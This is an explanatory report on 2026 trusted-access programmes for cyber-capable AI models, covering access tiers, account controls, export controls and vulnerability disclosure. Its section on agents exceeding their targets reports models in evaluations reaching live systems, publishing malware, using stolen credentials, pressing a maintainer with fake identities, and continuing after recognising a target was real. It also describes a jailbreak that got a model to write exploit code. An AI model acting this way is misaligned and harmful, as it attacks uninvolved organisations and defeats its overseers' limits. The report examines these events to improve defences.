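Each argument suits a different kind of defence. A few dozen organisations can repair a large share of the world's common software, so selecting them makes sense for finding and fixing flaws in their products. They cannot investigate an intrusion at every hospital and water utility, or test the private software each one uses. Many local defenders need access for that work, so OpenAI's approach suits it better.

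Both approaches left some decisions to the developer's discretion. OpenAI's objective criteria were most useful in the lower tier, where an identity check could remove some classifier blocks. Deciding whether someone should receive a model that will attack a live website takes more judgement. Anthropic acknowledged that it might not be the right body to run such an effort permanently, and suggested that an independent organisation with members from government and industry could be better suited to run it in the medium term.

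GPT-5.4-Cyber was not available to US government agencies at launch, although OpenAI was in talks with them, according to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program*. OpenAI did give the model to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute so they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

### The evidence at the time

OpenAI's evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex needed restrictions came from three sets of tests. On the first, professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, the model only matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. In the second, CVE-Bench, it had to find and exploit real flaws in web applications without seeing their source code. It succeeded 90 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex, a difference of about one challenge because OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's 40. In the third, Cyber Range,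 it had to carry out complete attacks on simulated networks.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to pass the company's threshold on all three. OpenAI considered this necessary but not sufficient for the "High" level. The simulated networks had no defenders who might notice an attack, and they lacked the clutter that makes the best attack route harder to find in a real network. The results support taking precautions more strongly than they support conclusions about what the model could do to a well-protected company.

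Anthropic had stronger evidence of a sudden improvement. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that the company used from Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges, on all ten attempts at each. That test could no longer distinguish between the best models. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in open-source projects from a general description, Mythos Preview scored 83 percent, compared with 67 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

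A test on the Firefox browser came closer to real attacks. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in one version of Firefox and asked it to turn them into exploits. Opus 4.6 had managed this only twice in several hundred earlier attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded far more reliably, but almost all of its successes relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed them, the model still did better than its predecessors, and it used four flaws in total across both versions of the test. The setup left out the browser's process sandbox, a layer of protection that an attacker would also have to defeat, so these exploits could not have taken over a user's computer on their own.

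Outsiders could check some of Anthropic's findings because the software's makers had already fixed the flaws. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. Fixed flaws like these are better evidence than a benchmark score, but a few striking examples do not show how often the model fails.

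Outside partners tested the model's cyber abilities, but the system card does not name them in its account of the tests. The model completed a simulated attack on a company network that would have taken an expert more than ten hours. It did not complete a simulation of an industrial control environment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The networks it defeated had weak security and no active defence. Anthropic regarded these results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because the model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

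Critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the advance. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new Trusted Access program gives Microsoft its most capable models* reports that some argued open-source models could already do similar things and that the announcement looked more like marketing. It adds that an early study gave Anthropic's claims only limited support. The suspicion is understandable, because a company benefits when people believe its product is too powerful to sell, but the fixed flaws and the outside tests are hard to dismiss as publicity. The criticism is stronger against the idea that only Mythos Preview could have found such flaws, and the value of defenders' head start depends on that idea being at least roughly true.

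The companies disagreed about how widely to share their models, and neither had much evidence for its position. Tests of a model's ability can show that it has abilities worth restricting, but not whether a thousand verified users will cause more harm than fifty chosen ones, or whether early access leads to faster repairs. OpenAI said it believed its current safeguards reduced the risk enough for broad deployment, but it published no figures on misuse by approved members with its April announcement. Anthropic promised to report within 90 days what it had learned and, where it could disclose them, the flaws its partners had fixed.

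### Microsoft's exchange with OpenAI

Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI agreed to give Microsoft its most capable models for security work through Trusted Access for Cyber. In return, Microsoft agreed to have its whole cybersecurity team help protect OpenAI's models and infrastructure and the two companies' shared customers, according to The Decoder, whose report relied on OpenAI's account.

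The exchange makes sense as a security measure. Vetting users does not prevent the theft of weights, so a developer of permissive models has good reason to seek help guarding them. The exchange is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's argument for objective criteria. Microsoft would probably have met any reasonable standard for a defender, but few other applicants could offer a large security team in return.

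Microsoft was also a Glasswing partner and did not depend on either developer. Its *AI-powered defense for an AI-accelerated threat landscape* reported that Mythos Preview did substantially better than earlier models on Microsoft's own test of detection engineering, the work of writing rules that recognise an attack in progress. Microsoft planned to use models like Mythos Preview to look for flaws in its own software during development, and to sell a scanning tool that combined several models, with a preview in June 2026. The tool could bring some of the benefit to customers without access to the restricted models.

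## Securing defenders' accounts and test environments, from April 2026

### The April access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 for about fifty chosen organisations. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of outsiders in a private online forum had used the model regularly since the day it was announced. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed person. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

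One member of the group had permission to evaluate Anthropic's models for an outside company, according to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says ‘We’re investigating’*. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reported that the group apparently used Mythos Preview for harmless jobs such as building simple websites, and that the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models. Fortune (2026) reported on 23 April that the group still had access.

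Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the access extended further. Nothing in these reports suggests that the outsiders copied the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access. The lack of attacks is less reassuring, because it depended on what the outsiders chose to do.

A more serious allegation followed in June, when Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that the US government had restricted exports of Mythos partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had used the model. The report relied on one unnamed source, and Semafor could not establish which organisation had gained access or how. The suspicion remains unconfirmed, whereas documents and a demonstration support the account of the April access.

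Anthropic had picked its Glasswing partners with care, but the outsiders gained access through a company that worked for Anthropic. A restricted model is only as secure as the least secure organisation with access to it, including contractors and evaluators as well as defenders. The risk also grows with the number of organisations. If each one independently has a 1 percent chance of losing control of an account in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent with 50 organisations and more than 99 percent with 500. A developer that wants to serve many defenders should therefore expect to lose some accounts and limit how much a thief can do with each one.

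### What each account control protects against

Since 1 June 2026, OpenAI has required individuals who use its most capable and permissive cyber models to turn on the Advanced Account Security setting. Organisations can instead attest that their single sign-on, which lets employees open many services with one company login, uses phishing-resistant authentication. OpenAI introduced the rule as it gave defenders wider access.

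Defenders need phishing-resistant authentication because a fake login page can capture a code sent by text message as easily as a password, and immediately pass it on to the real site. When a user instead registers a hardware security key with a website, the key creates a pair of matching numbers, keeps one secret and gives the other to the site. At each login, the site sends a random challenge, the browser adds the address of the page, and the key signs both with its secret number. A signature made on a fake page contains the wrong address, so the real site rejects it.

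Programs usually log in with an API key, a long string of characters sent with every request. Anyone who finds the key in a leaked file may be able to use the account without passing a login page. If the organisation replaces its keys every seven days, a stolen key works for a week at most, and for less time if the developer spots the misuse in its logs. Anthropic also recommends Workload Identity Federation, which removes the stored key. The organisation's own cloud or identity system confirms the program's identity, and the program then receives a credential that soon expires. An intruder who controls the computer running the program can still request new credentials, so the method protects against leaked keys better than against a compromised machine.

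Device rules address the risk of a compromised machine. Malware on a personal laptop can act through a session the user has already opened, however strong the login was. On a managed device, the organisation controls which software runs, installs updates and can cut off access for a laptop that behaves strangely.

When someone leaves, their employer can close their company-domain account, which uses the organisation's own email address, on their last day. The person would keep a personal account. Single sign-on makes this easier because the employer can end the person's access to every service with one change.

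Background checks and limits on the number of users are meant to guard against dishonest insiders. A check may uncover a false identity or a history of fraud, but it does little to predict whether someone with a clean record will later share access. Limiting the number of users leaves fewer people for an organisation to watch and fewer accounts for a thief to target.

None of these controls would clearly have prevented the April access on its own. The reported insider already had permission, so a stronger login would only have confirmed their identity. Managed devices, short-lived credentials and narrower permissions would probably have made the access harder to share.

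### Anthropic's requirements by tier

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had three access tiers by October 2026. Defense Access is for everyday defensive work, Red Team Access is for authorised offensive testing, and Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids. Applicants for higher tiers have to attest to more controls.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
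|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Multi-factor authentication; phishing-resistant from 15 December 2026 | Phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant, with single sign-on |
| API keys | Replaced at least every seven days; no static or long-lived keys from 15 December 2026 | Replaced at least every seven days | Replaced at least every seven days |
| Company-domain accounts | Not on the list of controls | Required | Required |
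| Devices | Not on the list of controls | Controlled by the organisation | Managed, with malware protection |
| Outbound network controls | Not on the list of controls | Required | Required |
| Background checks | Not on the list of controls | Required | Required |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Many versions, including codes sent by text message, do not resist phishing, so the December change matters for the lowest tier.

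Anthropic asks applicants for the two higher tiers to attest that they replace their API keys every seven days, but in its instructions for the Claude Console, where organisations manage their use of the models, it tells the same customers to turn keys off. The seven-day rule may be meant for other ways of reaching the models.

The Console enforces some of the requirements automatically. A workspace (a separate area with its own members) stays inactive until it has the settings its tier requires. If an organisation exceeds its user limit, which counts every administrator, all its workspaces lose the special access until the number falls. The higher tiers admit only members of the team named in the application. A company cannot add outside testers to its own access, because Anthropic wants the testing firm to apply separately. This rule addresses part of the weakness that the April access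 exposed, since each firm then has to meet the requirements itself.

Customers are responsible for more at the lowest tier. On Anthropic's Team plan, approval covers every user in the organisation, and the customer cannot limit it to security staff. Anthropic recommends that larger organisations use a separate workspace, role or cloud account for each tier, and give no special access to employees who do not need it.

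Security specialists call this principle "least privilege", which means giving each person only the access a task requires. It is one of three principles in Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from RUSI, a British defence and security institute. The others are data minimisation, which limits the information shared, and time-bound access, which ends on a set date. The paper also proposes common names for levels of access. A user with black-box access sees only a model's answers, while one with white-box access can inspect its weights and inner workings. Grey-box access lies between the two. The paper's Access–Risk Matrix helps developers and evaluators identify the security risks of third-party access.

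RUSI wrote the framework for evaluators, who test models for safety, and recommends that security concerns not impede tests that matter for safety. The framework therefore applies directly to people in the position of the reported insider in April, but it suits defenders less well. Most defenders have black-box access, so its three levels would put a user of a cyber-permissive model in the same class as a member of the public using a chatbot.

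The principles apply here better than the levels do. For example, a firm contracted for a two-week penetration test could receive two weeks of access. Anthropic's keys expire after seven days, but an approved user can keep renewing them.

### Agents that went beyond their targets

Account controls cannot stop an approved user's own agent from attacking the wrong system. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's live systems. According to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026), OpenAI later said that the models had compromised four services in all.

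The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to live systems, as it reported on 30 July in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The runs affected three organisations:

- Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials from one organisation and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.
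- Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to reach more of its infrastructure.
- An internal research model compromised an application that another company ran on the internet.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by then had noticed the activity.

The models kept their safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses for public models. Anthropic told them in the prompt they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour.

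Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That explains why the attacks began better than why some of them continued. In all four runs with Opus 4.7, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real, but carried on. The newer research model reached the same conclusion about its own target and stopped. Anthropic saw this as a possible sign that more advanced models behave better, but warned that three separate incidents were not a controlled comparison.

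The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had similar trouble in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve challenges on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

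AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and the agents did not break out of their sandbox. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the most that the models could do. It had not told the agents to avoid acting against outsiders, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. Agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

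By these figures, Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. Neither rate is dependable, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. In a technical report that Willison quotes, AISI was also uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. Anthropic later judged Mythos 5's behaviour severe, according to Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*.

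In August, Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that a second testing organisation had found models trying to compromise outside systems, sometimes successfully. Anthropic revealed a fourth incident of its own in September, according to Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026).

AISI warns that its conditions do not reflect public use of the models. They are somewhat closer to trusted access, where developers deliberately relax safeguards. For example, the first Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview with classifiers that raised alarms but blocked nothing. AISI names "privileged-access" settings and internal research as places where a capable agent may cause harm by exceeding its authority.

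### Keeping an agent within its limits

The most direct protection is an isolated test range, a simulated network with no route to real systems. If an agent there attacks the wrong machine, that machine is still simulated. Outbound network controls add a second barrier by restricting which addresses a computer can contact. The safest rule blocks every address except those on a short approved list. In Anthropic's July incidents, a working rule like this would have kept the models away from real companies, whatever the models had concluded about their surroundings.

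Some security experts want to go further and remove every connection, and one told Alspach that testers need a "true air gap". A developer can do this by keeping the model and the test range on the same closed network. A defender in a trusted access programme usually cannot, because the agent needs a connection to the model, which runs on the developer's or a cloud host's computers. The defender can leave only that connection open and download any necessary tools in advance.

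Even a narrow route can fail, as when OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Someone therefore also needs to watch the agent while it works. AISI's general security monitoring triggered an alert on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began, and staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI is now building finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It also intends to require a reason for each decision to grant internet access.

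A penetration test of a live system cannot take place on an isolated range, so the owner's authorisation has to set its limits. Anthropic requires in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It does not specify written approval, but this is more useful. If the document names the systems, dates and permitted actions, network staff can use it to see which addresses to allow, and a reviewer can later compare it with what the agent did.

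The tester can also copy the limits into the agent's instructions. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly listed the systems in scope. Instructions are weaker than a network block because the agent can misread them or find a reason to ignore them. An owner cannot give permission for other companies' systems that are connected to its own.

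### What self-attestation leaves unchecked

Many of these requirements depend on organisations describing their own controls truthfully. Anthropic asks applicants to attest to their controls, and OpenAI accepts an attestation about single sign-on. The Claude Console can count users and reject a long-lived key, but these checks do not show whether an employee's laptop has malware protection or whether a firewall blocks what it should, and an applicant may lie about both.

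An applicant can also honestly but wrongly believe that its test machines are isolated. In July, neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the test machines could reach the internet, so either company could have signed a sincere but false statement that the machines were isolated. Anthropic says that carefully checking every internet path before the tests would have helped to reveal the problem. A trusted access programme could ask applicants to run such a check and submit the results, which would be better evidence than a signed statement.

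Outsiders have had to rely heavily on the companies' own accounts of these incidents. Anthropic and AISI both said they were arranging independent reviews with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In August, dozens of members of the US Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. Both companies replied, but neither was as transparent as the members had demanded, according to Representative Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

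The hypothetical water utility should do much more than it must attest to. It would probably apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic's list of controls for that tier includes neither managed devices nor outbound network controls. But the utility may have to let an agent run an exploit to confirm the flaw in its spare controller, so it would have to isolate the test bench on its own initiative. The agent's computer needs to reach only the model and the spare controller. Before the test, a staff member should try to reach the plant's network and an outside website from that computer and confirm that both attempts fail.

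## Who was admitted and who decided, April to November 2026

### How membership grew

US government agencies could not use GPT-5.4-Cyber when OpenAI released it in mid-April 2026. By the end of the month, OpenAI was opening Trusted Access for Cyber to vetted federal, state and local agencies. Gold reported in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* that approved agencies would get versions of OpenAI's models with fewer guardrails. OpenAI had also held a workshop in Washington where staff from the Pentagon, the White House and other federal bodies tried its latest model.

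On 2 June, Anthropic announced that Project Glasswing would grow from about 50 organisations to about 200. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new members came from more than 15 countries and had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. They included organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors that had few members in the first group. Anthropic did not name the new members, but CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reported from its own sources that they included the cloud security company Netskope and the data management company Rubrik.

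Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. No American water utility serves nearly that many, so the hypothetical utility with the suspicious program would probably not have qualified, even though water was one of the new sectors. The company that makes the utility's controller would have had a better chance, because many of the new partners were suppliers whose code other organisations rely on. If admitted, it could have searched for the controller flaw itself.

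By November, OpenAI's programme, by then called Daybreak, had reached several European governments. OpenAI lists the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland among the bodies with access to its cyber models. Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. OpenAI also supplies NATO through the alliance's communications agency. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens in a month, but that figure doesn't measure how much safer its networks became.

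### The complaint about who came first

Many of the first organisations to get access already had large security teams. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) point out that the first Glasswing members were mostly large US firms, while many hospitals, utilities and port authorities lack the resources to use a model to improve their security. They warn that restricted access divides organisations into AI "haves and have-nots". Ee had co-written the 2025 IAPS report that proposed a coalition much like Glasswing, so he was not objecting to the basic idea.

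Poorer countries may have to wait longest for access. OpenAI's April action plan proposed extending its programme over time to allied democracies, a group that excludes many poorer countries. The governments and agencies OpenAI had listed as members by November were all European or part of NATO, but the list comes from an account of its work in Europe, so there may be members elsewhere.

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, give reasons to question the usual defence of this order, that everyone benefits when a large supplier fixes its software. They describe "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software, employ too few security staff and are slow to install updates. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 percent used two-factor authentication, and 19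 percent had given any staff security training in the past year.

According to Murphy and Stone, neglecting security could be a reasonable gamble in the past because skilled attackers were scarce and so left most poorly defended companies alone. AI makes each attack cheaper, so attackers can go after targets that were not worth their time before.

Trailing-edge organisations benefit from a supplier's fix only once they have installed it. Until then, the fix may help attackers, who can study the change to learn where the flaw was. Murphy and Stone report that one of them exploited several serious published flaws within hours, using Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older public model, with the flaws' descriptions and the code's change history. This is the experience of one researcher who was already an expert, but it suggests that a burst of fixes by Glasswing partners could temporarily put the customers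 slowest to install them in more danger.

Some customers can't install a fix promptly. In 2014, researchers found a flaw called Heartbleed in OpenSSL, a component that protects internet connections. The repair was simple, and operators of ordinary web servers upgraded quickly. But the makers of products such as industrial control systems had to rebuild and test their own software first, which took weeks. Products whose makers had gone out of business never received the fix.

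Giving these organisations a restricted model would not be enough either. A model could keep a list of a company's machines and flag those affected by a new flaw, but someone has to fit it to each company's mix of equipment, and the company has to pay to keep it running. Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, according to Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt's IAPS memo, *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*. They add that hospitals and utilities often cannot shut down equipment to install a fix, so they also need advice on what to do instead.

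Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to organise and help fund this work. Governments would first decide which defenders need help most, starting with services such as energy and water and with software that many sectors share. Developers, security firms and national laboratories would then turn the models into tools that work in those settings. Finally, engineers would visit the organisations to help install the tools. One existing example is UPGRADE, a programme of the US health research agency ARPA-H. The programme is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and repair flaws in hospital systems, and one team is building simulated hospitals to test them in.

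The developers accept much of the criticism. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told Gold that the company had to help everyone who needs cyber defence, not just "the Fortune 50". Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It planned to expand Glasswing further and widen access through its Cyber Verification Program. Meanwhile, it offered Claude Security, which uses publicly available models to search code for flaws and suggest fixes. It also offered trusted security teams the tools it had built to help Glasswing partners find flaws faster.

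Both companies had also offered usage credits when they launched their programmes. If Anthropic divided its $100 million equally among 200 organisations, each would get $500,000. A heavy user could spend that quickly. NATO's highest monthly use, 300 billion tokens, would cost $7.5 million at the price Anthropic charged for text sent to Mythos Preview, though NATO uses OpenAI's models, whose prices differ. Credits also don't pay for the staff who check a model's findings and install the fixes.

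If Murphy and Stone are right, admitting small operators earlier would have achieved little without this extra help. The order of admission mattered more to organisations that had the skills to use the models but had to wait, such as industrial equipment makers and foreign cyber agencies.

### Why Fable 5 disappeared in June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

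Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order*. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported.

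The department had used its power over exports, which can apply to people inside the country because giving a foreign national access to controlled technology may count as a "deemed export". National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. It also warns that a company could break such a rule without any foreign national logging in to the model, for example if an internal tool passed a foreign employee's requests to it.

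The order gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. They had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. It led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

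Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, several weaker models found the same flaws and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. It also says that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

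The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. The government had also reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had used Mythos, and *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that officials feared misuse by military intelligence users in China and Russia. A ban on foreign nationals fits these fears better than the jailbreak, which an American criminal could have used just as easily.

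On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. An unnamed source cited by Fatimah said there were more than 100, including many of the largest US companies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often, including work by defenders outside the programmes.

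The Glasswing partners that had Mythos 5 lost it for at least two weeks, and many partners, including those abroad, were still waiting on 30 June. But the order did not name the older Mythos Preview, and Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos confirmed that they could still use it. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that ENISA was invited to join Glasswing but then learned that it would not get access. Defenders who had used the public Fable 5 could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, which the order did not affect.

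### Who chooses the defenders

Neither developer claimed that it alone should always choose the defenders. Baker told Gold that OpenAI should not be among "the sole determinants of who gets access", and Anthropic had suggested that an independent organisation might take over its project.

The government became more involved in late June, when two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI began with 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026). The preview was of a general model and was not a programme for defenders, but it raised the same question of who chooses the users.

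The parties gave different accounts of how much power the government had over access. The Decoder reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". OpenAI, however, told Fortune (2026) that it shared names and the government gave feedback. When OpenAI prepared to release the model widely on 9 July, a White House official denied that the company needed clearance, saying, "No such permission is required or granted" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

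The official was right about the formal rules. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary review of new models and ruled out mandatory federal licensing. But the Commerce Department had forced a competitor to switch off two models less than two weeks before the White House's request became public, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than advice. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also wrote in terms of permission, saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*.

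Before the controls ended, Anthropic agreed to find and address security risks, cooperate with the government on rules for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that his department could restore the restrictions if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt give good reasons to involve the government. It has classified intelligence about attackers and knows which systems essential public services depend on. They propose that federal officials negotiate access agreements with developers on behalf of agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators. The agreements would also cover future models, so defenders would not need a new one for each release.

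When the government chose which organisations could use Mythos 5 in June, it did not reveal its criteria, so a rejected utility could not have known what to change. Altman supported extensive safety tests but wrote that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch". Outlook Business notes that Anthropic's relations with the government were already strained because the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It does not report that this dispute influenced the order, but outsiders cannot easily rule it out while the criteria are secret.

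Anthropic wants a law that lets the government block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. It has also begun drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would be based on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how much work an attacker must still do and how easily people can find the jailbreak. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. A published scale would at least have given Anthropic and the government a shared basis for their argument.

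*Giving Cyber Defenders First Access to Frontier AI Security Models*, by the software trade group BSA, calls for a voluntary, phased release of any model that is substantially better than others at finding and exploiting flaws. It proposes that governments and industry design a common process together. The process would have defined roles and criteria, include explanations of how decisions are made, and work across borders. This would address several complaints about the June decisions. For example, under an agreed international process, ENISA might have known in advance whether it qualified and what could end its access.

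BSA's plan would give the strongest tools to "the most capable and impactful" defenders first, which would not satisfy those who object to the order of admission. BSA represents software companies, some of which would be admitted early. The process would be voluntary, so developers could ignore it, and the proposal does not say who would make the final decision on an applicant.

### The open-weight alternative

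A defender who downloads an open-weight model doesn't need approval from a developer or a government. Nobody can switch the copy off remotely, and the defender can keep network plans and details of unfixed flaws on its own computers. An agency in ENISA's position could have used such a model in June. A small model can also be much cheaper to run than Mythos. But attackers can use open-weight models too, and a utility with no security staff would still need someone to run one.

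Open models can already handle some defensive work. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer known for open-weight models, was one of several models that found the same flaws as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests. Estimates differ on how long restricted models stay ahead on harder work. The table below applies three estimates to Mythos Preview, counting the first two from the model's announcement on 7 April and the third, Anthropic's, from the date of its forecast, 2 June.

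| Source and models covered | Estimated lag | When they would match Mythos Preview | Head start for an organisation admitted on 2 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt: Chinese models | 3 to 7 months | July to November 2026 | About 1 to 5 months |
| Ee and Kraprayoon: open-weight models | About 8 months | December 2026 | About 6 months |
| Anthropic: models from many other companies | 6 to 12 months | December 2026 to June 2027 | 6 to 12 months |

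The dates are rough because none of these estimates measures how long open-weight models take to match Mythos Preview at cyber tasks. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt compare Chinese and American models in general, Ee and Kraprayoon extend a past trend, and Anthropic made a prediction about its competitors.

Even so, the table shows how much of their head start organisations can lose by being admitted late. By the shortest estimate, the organisations that joined Glasswing in June had about a month before others could obtain a similar model. An organisation admitted in November would have had no head start with Mythos Preview by that estimate, and about a month by Ee and Kraprayoon's. A newer and stronger model could still have given it a head start, because each new restricted model starts another period in which defenders are ahead.

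Government review can use up this time too. Sobhan reports that the June executive order lets developers offer a model to the government for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners, but CyberScoop describes the 30 days as coming before public release. If trusted partners must wait for the review while open-weight developers keep working, a full 30 days would use up about a third of a three-month lead or an eighth of an eight-month one. If trusted partners can start during the review, they lose none of that lead.

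## Handling the vulnerabilities that shared models find, from April 2026

### Why findings need protection

A restricted model's findings can be as useful to an attacker as access to the model. A good vulnerability report identifies the faulty code, explains how to reach it and includes a small program that triggers the flaw. The software's maker needs all of this to write a fix. An attacker who gets the report first can skip the search and much of the testing without needing the model.

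A working exploit is the most dangerous part of a vulnerability report. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic's model wrote for the FreeBSD operating system. It gave full control of a machine to someone with no account on it. Anyone who stole the exploit could have used it without understanding how it worked.

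A released fix doesn't end the danger, as Murphy and Stone's test with an older model showed. Keeping a flaw secret until the fix is released doesn't always protect users either. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, by Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, cites the security company VulnCheck's figures on 884 vulnerabilities for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in 2025. Attackers had exploited about 29 percent of them on or before the day they were added to the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

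### From discovery to publication

Anthropic's search of open-source software is a well-documented example of how a finding moves from a model to the public. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for each step on its disclosure dashboard.

Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and told Mythos Preview to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies of the model at once and gave each a different file so they would not all find the same flaw. Each copy read the code, ran the program to check for suspected flaws, and wrote a report if it found one. Another copy then judged whether the flaw was real and serious.

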